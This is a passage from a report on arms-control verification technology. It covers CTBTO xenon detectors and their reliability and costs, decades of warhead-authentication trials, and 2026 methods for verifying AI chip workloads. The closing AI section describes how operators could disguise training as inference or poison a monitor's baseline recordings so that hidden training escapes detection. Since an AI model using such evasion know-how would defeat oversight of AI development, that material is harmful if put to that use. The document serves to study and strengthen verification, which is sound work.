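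The European Union has also funded measurements of the normal background since 2008. In 2025 the CTBTO was running three transportable systems in Japan for this purpose.

### Four designs and a test in Freiburg

German scientists had measured xenon at Schauinsland since 1980. They spent a week collecting each sample on charcoal cooled with liquid nitrogen, then took it to a laboratory in Freiburg, where experts could adjust the analysis to suit it. This method would not have worked for 40 stations that had to report every day, many of them from remote islands. The CTBTO wanted automatic systems that local staff could look after. The systems had to deliver at least 95% of their data and be down for no more than 15 days a year.

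From the mid-1990s, four government laboratories developed systems to meet these requirements. Each country has since produced a newer design:

| Country | First system and its developer | Supplier of the first system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ARSA, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) | None; never sold commercially | Xenon International |
| Sweden | SAUNA, Swedish Defence Research Agency | Gammadata | SAUNA III |
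| France | SPALAX, Atomic Energy Commission | Environnement S.A. | SPALAX NG |
| Russia | ARIX, Khlopin Radium Institute | Khlopin Radium Institute | MIKS |

In 1999 the CTBTO began a comparison that grew into the International Noble Gas Experiment. Between October 1999 and February 2001, scientists ran the four systems side by side in Freiburg. They measured city air and injected known mixtures of radioactive xenon to check the readings. All four met the required sensitivity, and their measurements were accurate to within about 10–20%.

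The next phase tested the systems at real monitoring stations. The makers first had free access to install and adjust them. Station operators and the CTBTO then had to run each type for at least six months before the CTBTO installed more.

Keeping the systems running proved much harder than reaching the required sensitivity. Between July 2004 and July 2008, they were down for 2,487.5 of 9,605 operating days (25.9%), or about 95 days a year for each system, over six times the limit. Failed detectors could take weeks or months to repair. Local staff could fix many gas-processing faults within days, but only if they had the spare parts. At Schauinsland, a broken detector cooler stopped the French system for more than ten months from April 2006. In spring 2008 a compressor failed, and the station had to wait for parts.

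The systems have become more reliable since then. In 2024 the certified ones delivered 87.3% of the expected data, according to the CTBTO. This is still below the original 95% requirement, which the particle samplers at the same kind of station exceeded.

### A new generation

By June 2025 the CTBTO had installed 32 of the 40 planned noble gas systems and certified 26. Neither figure had changed by the end of the year, although the CTBTO installed five new-generation systems in 2025, some of which probably replaced older ones.

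The main improvements are shorter sampling times and better sensitivity. Xenon International produces four samples a day, and its detection limit for xenon-133 is about a seventh of what the IMS requires. According to Cegelec Défense's brochure *SPALAX NG* (2023), the new French system draws in 45 cubic metres of air an hour, compared with 15 to 20 for its predecessor. It also combines coincidence counting with a germanium detector, so it should measure all four isotopes well.

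These instruments took a long time to develop. The Swedish laboratory tested its first prototype in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and the commercial version went on sale in 2004, according to a company brochure, Scienta SAUNA Systems' *Solutions for Automated Radionuclide Xenon Detection*. Topin, Greau and colleagues (2015), in *SPALAX new generation*, presented the new French design about ten years after industry began producing the first one. Xenon International has the best-documented schedule:

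| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2016 to June 2017 | Performance and data-quality tests |
| July 2017 to July 2018 | Field test in Virginia next to a Swedish system |
| August 2018 to September 2019 | Engineering for production |
| 2020 to January 2022 | CTBTO acceptance tests at the factory and Schauinsland |
| January 2023 | First commercial order |
| May 2024 | First commercial delivery |

The Xenon International prototype worked well in its 2017–18 field test, delivering data for 1,439 of 1,471 possible samples, but a commercial unit took almost six more years to deliver. The CTBTO requires at least a year of testing for any new design. PNNL reports that Xenon International spent six months of that year at the manufacturer, Teledyne Brown Engineering, and six at Schauinsland. GDMS, an American contractor, was the first commercial customer and waited 16 months for its system, according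 to its *Initial Operational and Processing Experience for Data from the First Commercial Unit*.

### The economics of a few dozen units

If each of the 40 noble gas systems lasts 15 years, the CTBTO has to replace between two and three a year. If those orders were split equally among four designs, each maker would get about two every three years. Governments also buy a few systems for their own monitoring networks. Karlsson's 2025 poster for the Swedish manufacturer, *Lessons learned SAUNA III*, lists eight units of the company's newest model. Five are in the IMS, and three, including a laboratory version, belong to other customers.

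Demand could rise suddenly. Once the treaty is in force, its members will decide whether to install noble gas systems at all 80 radionuclide stations, which would double the main market. But nobody knows when that will happen, so a company cannot sensibly build a larger factory in advance.

With so few sales, recovering development costs can add a lot to the price of each unit. A hypothetical $20 million development cost would add $2 million per unit if spread over ten sales, or $500,000 if spread over 40. The makers can avoid charging this much because government laboratories did most of the research. There is no published total for the cost of developing any of the four designs.

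Prices are also hard to find. The best evidence comes from the US Air Force, which buys a related system called ARCS for its own network. In February 2020 it gave Teledyne Brown Engineering a contract worth up to $40 million over about eight years for ARCS systems and spares. The contract record, HigherGov's *FA702220D0003*, shows one bid and says the government believed no other company could supply the system. By mid-2026 the Air Force had committed $28.6 million, according to Federal Compass' *FA702220D0003*, or about $4.5 million a year. These sums and the ones below are not adjusted for inflation.

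The orders do not show how many systems the money bought, but HigherGov's *FA702220D0003-FA702221F0049* describes an April 2021 order of $4.29 million as "production units". If the plural means at least two systems, each cost no more than about $2.1 million, and possibly much less. The same record shows that the order's end date moved from October 2022 to August 2023. A later order, worth $4.13 million, runs for 19 months from February 2026, according to HigherGov's *FA702220D0003-FA702226F0030* (2026). A customer that needs a replacement may therefore have to order it well before the old system fails.

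The lack of competition extends to maintenance. The Air Force planned to buy a test bench for ARCS components from Teledyne Brown Engineering without competition, according to an Air Force notice. But ARCS uses standard vacuum pumps made by Pfeiffer, and a $101,900 order in May 2025 for work or parts related to these pumps attracted 20 offers, according to Federal Compass' *FA830725PB029*. Using standard parts can therefore give the customer a choice of suppliers for repairs, even if only one company can build the whole instrument.

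Standard parts did not prevent every fault in SAUNA III. Karlsson reports that some pumps wore out because of supplier defects and pressure changes, and that both metal and plastic drains corroded. The software crashed and lost data when the internet connection failed. The manufacturer replaced pumps, fixed bugs and began testing new parts. These faults are ordinary in a new product, but a company with eight units in use has few chances to find them before they affect a monitoring station.

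Upkeep is already a large task for the CTBTO. In 2025, 14 of its 62 equipment replacement projects involved noble gas systems, a number equal to 44% of the noble gas systems installed. Manufacturers also visited stations for preventive maintenance. If one of them left the business, the CTBTO might have to replace working systems because nobody could repair them.

Buying only one design would simplify training and the supply of spare parts, and give its maker more regular orders. It would also make every station vulnerable to the same fault and require Russia or the United States to trust equipment from the other's laboratories. Keeping several designs costs more but lets governments compare results from instruments that different countries developed independently.

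## Measuring secret warheads: laboratory research from 1967 to today

Government laboratories began research in the 1960s on machines that identify nuclear warheads. Inspectors have not yet used these machines under any treaty, whereas monitoring stations use xenon detectors every day. If a treaty required states to destroy warheads, inspectors would have to check that the sealed containers entering a dismantlement plant held real warheads and not dummies.

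Warhead authentication is the task of confirming that a declared warhead is genuine. Inspectors have to be sure of the answer without learning how the warhead works, so they cannot open its container. Nuclear-armed states keep their designs secret, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help other states acquire nuclear weapons.

### What radiation gives away

Warheads contain plutonium, highly enriched uranium or both, and some of the radiation from these metals escapes through the casing. A kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium emits about 60,000 neutrons a second, compared with about one for weapons-grade uranium, so a neutron counter can find plutonium easily but may miss uranium. Gamma rays carry more information, because each isotope emits them at its own set of energies.

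A gamma-ray spectrum shows how many rays arrive at each energy. A good spectrum taken from a metre or two away can reveal which isotopes a warhead contains, the shape of its nuclear material and the thickness of the materials around it. Anderson, Beach and colleagues (2012), in *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement*, reviewed British verification research for the Ministry of Defence. When they asked whether inspectors could see selected parts of the spectrum, scientists at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's warheads, replied that "if it's useful, it's too sensitive to give away."

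### Attributes, templates and how to fool them

An attribute system checks whether an object has a few agreed properties, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium. A template system compares the object's radiation with a stored measurement of a warhead of the same type. In both cases, an information barrier hides the measurements and shows the inspector only whether the object passed.

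Attribute systems are simpler, but many objects that are not warheads could pass. The agreed threshold also has to be well below the true plutonium mass, which is secret. If a warhead contains 4 kilograms of plutonium and the threshold is 2 kilograms, the host could remove 1.9 kilograms before the inspection and the machine would still show a green light. A host could also add other radioactive isotopes to imitate plutonium. AWE scientists thought they could detect this because no substitute would match both plutonium's gamma-ray energies and its decay rate.

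A template can reveal missing material that an attribute test would not detect. But if the reference warhead is a fake, every identical fake will match it. American experts suggested in 1997 that the host should present several objects of one type and let the inspectors choose a few at random. A computer would check that the chosen objects matched, then store their average spectrum under two locks, one controlled by each side. This would expose a single fake among real warheads, but not a group in which every object was the same fake. Inspectors could reduce that risk by choosing the reference from missiles in service, since a state is unlikely to arm its own forces with fakes.

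The stored template is itself secret, so both sides have to guard it for as long as they need it. Two similar types of warhead may also have nearly the same spectrum. The 1997 experts gave the American Trident I and Trident II warheads as a possible example.

### Field Test 34

The United States ran its first large trial in 1967. President Johnson's government had offered to transfer up to 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses, and it wanted to know what Soviet inspectors would learn if they watched American weapons being taken apart. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a 2010 history of such trials by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, describes the trial from its declassified report.

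From June to October, 26 American inspectors, working in teams of two or four, examined 72 objects at four nuclear weapons plants. Forty were real weapons due for retirement and 32 were fakes. The designers made four kinds of fake. They expected inspectors to detect three of them, each at a higher level of access than the last, and never to detect the fourth.

| Access | What inspectors could do with the weapon | Correct calls | Classified facts exposed in the whole exercise |
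|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Weigh and measure the outside | 48% | 34 |
| Second | Also look through access doors and use a Geiger counter | 68% | 41 |
| Third | Also take photographs and use neutron and gamma-ray detectors | 75% | 60 |
| Highest | Also study X-ray images | 80% | 112 |

The inspectors with the least access were right less often than if they had called every object genuine, which would have been correct 56% of the time (40 ÷ 72). At the highest level of access, adding X-ray images exposed 52 more classified facts but raised the share of correct calls by only five percentage points. Team size made little difference.

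The inspectors also had to check the uranium and plutonium recovered from the weapons. The hosts cheated 187 times, for example by remotely adjusting an instrument so that it showed 2% too much uranium-235. Applied to the whole 60,000 kilograms, that trick would have let the United States keep roughly 1,200 kilograms. The inspectors caught seven of the 187 attempts, mostly because equipment had failed or laboratory staff had made mistakes. Three professional scientists from one of the plants missed all 12 attempts to deceive them.

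The test's report described a 4% detection rate as a substantial risk for a cheating host. At that rate, a host that cheated 20 times would have a better than even chance of being caught, if each attempt were independent. But a careful host could prevent most of the faults that revealed the cheating. The report also advised letting inspectors use their own laboratories and equipment, which was a sounder defence.

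The paper also recommended a special dismantlement plant with standard tools that would reveal little about any particular weapon. It concluded that inspectors would need complete access to be reasonably certain that the weapons were genuine.

### A Soviet warhead at sea

In July 1989 American scientists measured a Soviet warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which had earlier placed seismometers near the Soviet test site, organised the visit with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Soviet Union wanted to show that a treaty could limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The US government said nobody could verify such a limit, and it discouraged the scientists from going.

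The Americans placed a germanium gamma-ray detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead for around 20 minutes. They kept the full spectrum, which showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239. It also showed gamma rays from the decay of uranium-232, a sign that some of the uranium had once been in a reactor. Thomas Cochran, who led the team, said they took only one reading because readings from several distances might have revealed the warhead's internal layout.

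Soviet scientists tried to detect the warhead from further away. A neutron detector on a helicopter detected it from 30 and 80 metres, but gamma-ray counters on a nearby ship did not. The neutron detector could show that a neutron source was on board but not what kind of weapon it was.

The visit showed that a government could relax its secrecy rules when it had a political reason. Most analysts think the single spectrum revealed no important design secrets. But the spectrum did not settle authentication, and Anderson and colleagues mention suggestions that the object was not a warhead. START did not cover sea-launched cruise missiles. Instead, the two governments separately promised to deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear ones each.

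### The Energy Department's four options

In 1996 the US Department of Energy expected a third START treaty that would require Russia and the United States to dismantle warheads. It asked experts from its laboratories and plants how inspectors could monitor the work. Their report of May 1997 compared four arrangements, with estimated costs to the American hosts in dollars of that time:

| Arrangement | Confidence without sharing weapons design data | Confidence if the two sides share it | Preparation and first inspection | Later costs |
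|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor storage areas and follow warheads as far as the dismantlement area | Low | Moderate | $2.5 million | $0.12 million per inspection |
| Also check everything that enters or leaves a closed part of that area | Moderate | High | $12.0 million | $5.5 million a year for permanent inspectors |
| Follow warheads to individual rooms and search the rooms before and after, without permanent checks at the gates | Moderate | Moderate to high | $6.5 million | $0.2 million per inspection |
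| Also watch the dismantlement, directly or by camera | Moderate | High | $6.5 million | $0.2 million per inspection |

In 2024 prices, the permanent inspectors would cost about $11 million a year. Periodic inspections, at $0.2 million each, would cost less unless there were more than 27 a year. These figures cover only the American side, and Russia had at least four dismantlement plants while the United States had one.

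The arrangements depend on a chain of custody, an unbroken record showing that nobody has swapped or opened an item. Inspectors maintain the chain with seals, tags, cameras and searches. The experts found that it might have to begin at a military base, because it would be very hard to tell what was inside a container once it reached the dismantlement plant.

They also suggested further research on a way to link a warhead to its parts. Inspectors would irradiate the warhead with neutrons, which would split a few atoms and create short-lived radioactive products. After dismantlement, the proportions of these products in the nuclear parts would show when the warhead had been irradiated. If this matched the recorded date, the parts had probably come from that warhead. The method does not depend on the warhead's design, but it requires a neutron source near high explosives.

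Russia and the United States never concluded the treaty for which the department was preparing.

### The Trilateral Initiative's machine

The Trilateral Initiative had the more limited aim of placing surplus American and Russian weapons material under permanent IAEA monitoring. The partners considered proving that the material came from warheads, but decided this would expose too many secrets. The IAEA would instead accept material in its classified shape and check that it was weapons-grade plutonium. The partners' machine could therefore pass a piece of plutonium that had never been part of a weapon.

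They agreed on three attributes:

- the container holds plutonium;
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons material (plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel usually has a much higher ratio);
- the mass is above a threshold set separately for each storage site.

American, Russian and IAEA scientists described the design of the machine, known as the AVNG, in a joint paper, *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001). The AVNG combines a germanium gamma-ray detector with a neutron counter, both familiar tools of IAEA inspectors.

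The gamma-ray detector confirms that plutonium is present and measures the isotope ratio, and the neutron counter helps find the mass. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at almost the same moment, so the counter can estimate the amount of plutonium-240 from how often neutrons arrive in groups. Suppose it finds 240 grams, and the gamma rays show that plutonium-240 makes up 6% of the plutonium. The total mass is then 240 ÷ 0.06 = 4,000 grams. If the threshold is 2,000 grams, the inspector sees a green light and learns neither the mass nor the exact ratio.

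### How each side could trust it

To keep the machine from retaining or transmitting the secret measurements, the designers left out hard drives and put the software on chips that nobody can rewrite. The machine holds classified data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Metal shielding blocks radio signals, and the few data lines carry signals in only one direction. If anyone opens the machine during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power.

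The designers also gave the machine two modes so that inspectors could test whether the host had rigged it. In open mode, inspectors measure unclassified plutonium and can see all the data, while in secure mode they see only the lights. The detectors and computers receive no signal indicating which mode is in use, so they should behave the same way in both. Each session starts with a background measurement and a check of the neutron counter against a californium source.

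The unclassified samples used in these tests may differ greatly from the secret items, so a machine could work well on the samples and badly on the real inventory. The scientists proposed an electronic simulator that would feed artificial detector signals into the machine, so inspectors could test it without relying on the host's samples.

Inspectors also need to know that nobody altered the machine before it arrived. The IAEA could build it, but the host might examine it for up to 18 months. Mayhew points out in *Verification Is Possible*, a 2021 paper on the initiative, that the host might also reject it without giving a reason or returning it. The partners preferred to have the states build several identical copies. The IAEA would take one away for examination and seal the rest. If a host had rigged five of ten copies and inspectors examined two chosen at random, they would have a 78%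 chance of picking at least one rigged copy, though they would still have to recognise the alteration.

American scientists demonstrated an early version at Los Alamos in June 1999 and another, which measured six attributes, in the summer of 2000. Both had occasional faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the information barrier hid the diagnostic data engineers needed. Langner and colleagues suggested sending error codes over a one-way link to a private display for the host.

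### Why the initiative stopped

After nearly 200 meetings, the American and Russian governments ended the initiative in September 2002. The joint working group reported that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. That was optimistic, because the partners had not settled how to authenticate the equipment or what to do if an item failed the test. They had also developed the method only for plutonium, although warheads contain uranium too.

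Political and practical disagreements did more damage. The United States wanted to submit whole plutonium cores, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get permission from Moscow to negotiate an agreement. A separate 2000 deal between the two countries on plutonium disposal drew attention away from the project, and new presidents had other priorities.

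Money was a smaller obstacle. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, later gave Mayhew an unofficial estimate of $10 million a year for equipment, inspectors, travel and support. He did not say which year's dollars he meant, and the three parties never agreed on an official figure.

American and Russian laboratories kept working on the machine without the IAEA. They demonstrated a prototype in 2009 and tested it as late as 2010, to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. The demonstration came almost 12 years after the joint technical work began in December 1997. The IAEA would still have to authenticate the machine before using it.

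### Three people at Aldermaston

Britain began its own research after a defence review in 1998. AWE measured the radiation from its in-service Trident warheads and from two older types that it was dismantling. Its scientists found that simple instruments could detect nuclear material in a warhead, but often only from within a few metres. While AWE was dismantling the Chevaline warhead, air samples and surface wipes also picked up traces of materials used in the weapon.

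The programme was small, with three full-time staff at Aldermaston in 2000. By 2011 it had seven, plus part-time help equal to about 12 more. No budget has been published, but if each of those 19 full-time equivalents cost £150,000 a year including overheads, the annual bill would have been just under £3 million.

Anderson and colleagues thought the scientists had made good progress in planning a dismantlement process that foreign inspectors could monitor. But they found few technical papers after a decade of work and called the resources "seriously insufficient". They recommended a written plan with milestones for 2015 and 2020. They could not judge the quality of the experiments because security rules limited what they could see, even though several of them had clearances.

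### Norway plays the nuclear power

In 2007 Britain and Norway began the first joint research on warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. To avoid exposing secrets, they swapped roles. Norwegians played "Torland", which had promised to dismantle ten nuclear bombs, and British scientists played inspectors from "Luvania". The exercises took place at a Norwegian nuclear site and used radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium.

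The two countries designed an information barrier together, and each built a prototype from ordinary commercial parts. The barrier checked only whether the gamma rays matched the declared material. The inspectors used it four times in June 2009 and got a green light each time. They reported high confidence that the declared objects had passed through the whole process.

The exercise showed that the two teams could carry out the procedures, but because the hosts never tried to cheat, it did not show whether the inspectors would catch a fake. Both governments also concluded that finding radioactive material was not enough to identify a warhead.

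Ordinary mistakes were more revealing. The hosts had too few escorts and sometimes left inspectors alone with the containers. Because of a misunderstanding, inspectors took measurements that only the hosts were supposed to take. An employee who knew nothing about the exercise pulled on a sealed door. In a real inspection, any of these incidents could have led to an accusation of spying or cheating.

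### Measuring real warheads with an ally

The joint American–British programme could go further, because a 1958 agreement lets the two countries exchange classified weapons data. The two governments described its first 15 years (2000–2015) in a report published by NNSA, the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons. In April 2001 they began measuring British warheads and components with equipment from both countries.

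Researchers found that no single technique could confirm everything a state might declare about a warhead. Combining several worked better, especially if one of them sent neutrons or other radiation into the object. Sending in radiation helps when shielding blocks the warhead's own radiation, but it requires safety zones around the equipment and may reveal more secrets.

The programme defined dismantlement as separating the nuclear material from the high explosive. In the simplest case, one container goes into the plant and two come out. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that the nuclear container holds some plutonium or uranium. Showing that the explosives container holds none is harder, because shielding could hide the material. The most useful measurement would show that all the original nuclear material is in the nuclear container, but the technology for this was not ready. AWE had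 the same difficulty tracking the mass of nuclear material, because removing parts of a warhead changes how much radiation reaches the detector.

The two countries also practised inspections inside their weapons plants. At Burghfield in England in 2002, small disagreements quickly led to mistrust, but the teams later began to compromise. At the Pantex plant in Texas in 2006, staff gave scripted answers to protect secrets, so the visitors wondered whether they were talking to real employees. In a 2008 exercise, a physicist acted as the information barrier.

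The largest exercise, in November 2011, followed 18 months of preparation. The teams dismantled a realistic mock-up containing real nuclear material and simulated explosives. They built a "room within a room" from tamper-indicating panels, cameras, seals and radiation detectors, so that nobody could remove material unnoticed. But Britain and the United States had trusted each other with nuclear secrets for half a century, so the exercise provides little evidence about whether Russia or China would accept the same equipment.

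The US government and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification in December 2014. More than 25 countries, with and without nuclear weapons, have taken part. They divided the path from a deployed warhead to the disposal of its material into 14 steps and studied which monitoring methods would suit each one. France and Germany organised practical exercises in Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and 2022. Russia and China are not full partners, so two governments that would have to use the methods have yet to approve them.

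### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

An information barrier protects secrets that the machine has already measured. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to avoid recording those secrets. They borrowed from cryptography the zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

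The method compares a declared warhead with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through both. Detectors behind each object are filled with tiny droplets, some of which turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. Before the measurement, the host secretly gives each detector a starting number of bubbles, chosen so that a genuine warhead should bring every detector to the same total.

For example, suppose the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles, and a genuine warhead should produce 2,000 in one detector. The host starts that detector with about 3,000. Chance makes the total vary by about 71, the square root of 5,000. If the object is genuine, the inspector sees roughly 5,000 bubbles and learns nothing about the 2,000. If a fake lets more neutrons through and adds 2,400, the total is 5,400, which exceeds the agreed total by 400, more than five times the normal variation.

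A host could try to adjust the starting numbers to suit a fake. The inspector guards against this by choosing at random which set of detectors goes behind which object. A set prepared for the fake would have an even chance of ending up behind the reference warhead, where the totals would be wrong. Repeating the test can make successful cheating very unlikely.

Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico tried the method at Princeton and reported the results in 2016. They used 14-million-electronvolt neutrons to compare arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes about five centimetres wide, and the detectors distinguished matching arrangements from different ones. The experiment demonstrated the principle on simple objects, without plutonium or explosives.

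A fake might still pass if its materials affected neutrons in the same way as the real ones. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a method sensitive to individual isotopes. They fired X-rays of up to 2.52 million electronvolts at stand-ins for warheads. Nuclei of each isotope absorb and re-emit rays at particular energies, in this case near 2.2 million electronvolts. The rays then passed through a foil whose composition only the host would know, which disguised the measurement. In results published in 2018, the team could tell stand-ins containing uranium from fakes.

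Both methods still need a genuine reference warhead. They also need a radiation source near the weapon, and that source would have to meet the safety rules that restricted such techniques in the American–British programme.

Cryptography could also help with declarations. In 2019 Philippe, Glaser and the computer scientist Edward Felten proposed that a state hand over a scrambled list of its warheads. A mathematical function turns each entry into a short code. Changing one character of the entry produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the entry. The state adds a long random number to each entry so that others cannot find the entry by trying every likely location. The state can later reveal one entry at a time, and inspectors can check that each matches the code they received years earlier. This stops a state from changing its declaration later, but inspectors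 still need measurements to find out whether the original was true.

### What governments paid

No government has published its total spending on warhead authentication research. The costs are spread across weapons laboratories, whose staff and equipment mostly serve other programmes. The research also used real warheads and secure buildings, which would have been very expensive for anyone who did not already own them.

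University funding is easier to trace. In 2014 the US government gave $25 million over five years to the Consortium for Verification Technology, a group of universities led by the University of Michigan. In 2019 it gave a successor another $25 million over five years. The two grants total roughly $60 million in 2024 prices. The universities also worked on detecting nuclear tests and secret production of nuclear material, so only part of the money went to warhead research.

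The grants paid for students as well as research, and many of the students later joined the national laboratories. These recruits matter in a field where a working group may have only three people. The five-year term also gave professors more security than the annual university programmes for seismology did in the 1990s.

### Wasted effort or an option kept open

No treaty has used these machines because no treaty has required states to dismantle warheads in front of inspectors. Existing agreements limited missiles, launchers and deployed warheads, which governments could monitor with satellites, visual inspections and simpler detectors. The technology was also unfinished whenever political interest was strongest. Mayhew describes a trap in which governments neglect the technical work when no agreement is in sight, then lose political will before the equipment is ready.

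Four decades of trials arguably mostly showed again the conflict between access and secrecy that the 1967 test had already measured. The British–Norwegian information barrier of 2009 checked only for the presence of a radioactive material, although the Trilateral Initiative had designed a machine to check three attributes years earlier. Britain and Norway had good reasons to keep their device simple, but it did not bring inspectors closer to recognising a warhead.

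The argument for treating the research as an option is that it takes a long time. The Energy Department expected to need one to two years just to prepare its plants, and the AVNG took almost 12 years to reach its demonstration. A government that started only after signing a treaty would probably be too late. Judging by the known budgets, keeping small teams at work was also cheap compared with running the International Monitoring System.

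The option argument is more convincing for the AVNG and the measurements on real warheads than for the research as a whole. A future team could reuse the AVNG's design and its lessons about hidden faults. But an option loses value if each generation has to start again, which the lack of common performance measures made more likely. The 1967 test measured how many fakes inspectors recognised and how many secrets they saw. The British–Norwegian exercises produced no comparable detection rate because they included no cheating, and the main results of the 2011 exercise were lessons about procedures and cooperation.

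When Norwegian scientists reviewed the British research, they asked how large a defect the system must be able to detect. Without an agreed standard, such as detecting a missing half-kilogram of plutonium nine times out of ten, a programme could not show that its machine was better than the last one, and the next programme had no target to improve on.

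## AI verification in 2026: methods, funders and proposals

AI verification means checking claims about what an operator's AI chips are doing or how a developer trained a model. As in warhead inspections, the inspected party has secrets to protect. An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

Developers use AI chips, often called GPUs, mainly for training and inference. In training, the chips repeatedly adjust a model's weights to improve its performance. In inference, they run the finished model to answer requests. An agreement might allow a data centre to do inference but forbid large training runs, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart without seeing the weights.

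### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work took place as described and that the resulting models meet the rules, for example by passing a safety test. They must also confirm that known data centres are doing no undeclared work and that nobody is hiding other data centres.

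The paper describes six largely independent approaches: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A full version of any one approach could in principle verify compliance on its own. The researchers drew these conclusions from existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and did not test the methods. They considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

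Finding hidden data centres would depend heavily on national technical means and other intelligence. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends combining satellite and infrared images with spying and records of chip sales. The other verification tasks need more cooperation from the host country.

### Measuring a chip's power supply

A GPU's power draw changes with its workload. Training, unlike inference, includes a step in which the chip updates the model's weights. Memory speed probably limits this step, and the chip's power draw dips briefly during it.

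Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 language models and 25 other types of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The chip also reports its own power use, but the operator controls the software that reads those figures and could falsify them.

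The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They tested each disguise on software that had seen only the other three, and the software caught at least 99% of the samples for three of them. The fourth disguise mixed inference with a form of training that changes only a small set of added weights. The software caught this 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, until the researchers added a rule to detect the dip in power, which raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a cheating operator would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long to do the same training.

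*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), published in November, reports a trial of a monitor that flags anything that looks different from recordings of permitted work, so inspectors do not have to predict how an operator might cheat. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 GPU, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

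Even that could be too many for a large site. If 10,000 GPUs each had a monitor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would face about 27,000 false alarms a day. A single alarm is a poor basis for estimating the rate, and a real system could combine readings from many chips. But seismologists had a similar problem in 1959, when they estimated that unidentified earthquakes would far outnumber the inspections anyone would accept.

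The monitor's reliability also depends on its recordings of permitted work, much as a warhead template's depends on the reference warhead. Kimpson found that leaving out a permitted activity made the monitor raise alarms almost constantly, which inspectors would notice. But an operator could secretly run training during the recording and cause a failure that goes undetected. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. Testing the monitor with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of it.

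Both trials used a single GPU, and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards, with 168 million weights. Neither shows how well the method would work in a data centre with thousands of chips, or against an operator who kept adjusting a disguise to defeat the detector.

### Recording network traffic

During a large training run, chips constantly exchange data. A network tap copies this traffic so that inspectors can later compare it with what the declared work should have produced. The conference paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture and process the traffic in a way both sides could trust.

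Baker and colleagues think engineers could add taps to existing chips, although the strongest versions would require new hardware next to the chips. Researchers still have to work out how to use the traffic to show that a group of chips ran only the declared work. Taps also put secrets at greater risk than power probes do, because the traffic may contain parts of the model, so taps would need something like an information barrier.

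### Re-running a sample of the work

In a spot check, the operator divides its declared work into blocks and saves the state of the computation at the start and end of each. It commits to these records by giving inspectors a short code for each, as in the 2019 proposal for warhead declarations. Inspectors choose some blocks at random, rerun them on computers they trust, and compare the results.

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 blocks of work, of which 50 are false, and every block has a 5% chance of selection. Each false block has a 95% chance of escaping, so the chance that all 50 escape is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. Inspectors therefore have a 92% chance of selecting at least one. For a sampling rate s and m false blocks, the general formula is:

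chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s)^m

| Share of blocks re-run | 10 false blocks | 50 false blocks | 500 false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99% |

The chance of detection depends on the number of false blocks, not the total number of blocks. Spot checks are therefore good at catching large violations, such as a long training run hidden behind many false declarations. Re-running 5% of the work takes about 5% of the original computing. If the operator used 10,000 chips, inspectors would need about 500 similar chips for the same length of time.

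The table's figures hold only if inspectors recognise every false block they re-run. But rounding can make the same calculation give slightly different results on different hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol that accepts differences within a set tolerance. If a cheating operator could keep half of its false blocks within the tolerance, the 92% chance of detection in the example would fall to 72%. Baker and colleagues call for tests to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

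A spot check cannot find work the operator never declared. Baker and colleagues therefore combine it with power meters, which inspectors would use to estimate the total computing the chips did. If the declared blocks accounted for much less than this estimate, the operator would have to explain the difference.

### Security features in chips

Some AI chips can already report securely on the code they are running. Nvidia's version is part of Confidential Computing, a set of features that protects data while the chip is using it. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually check declarations more precisely than external devices.

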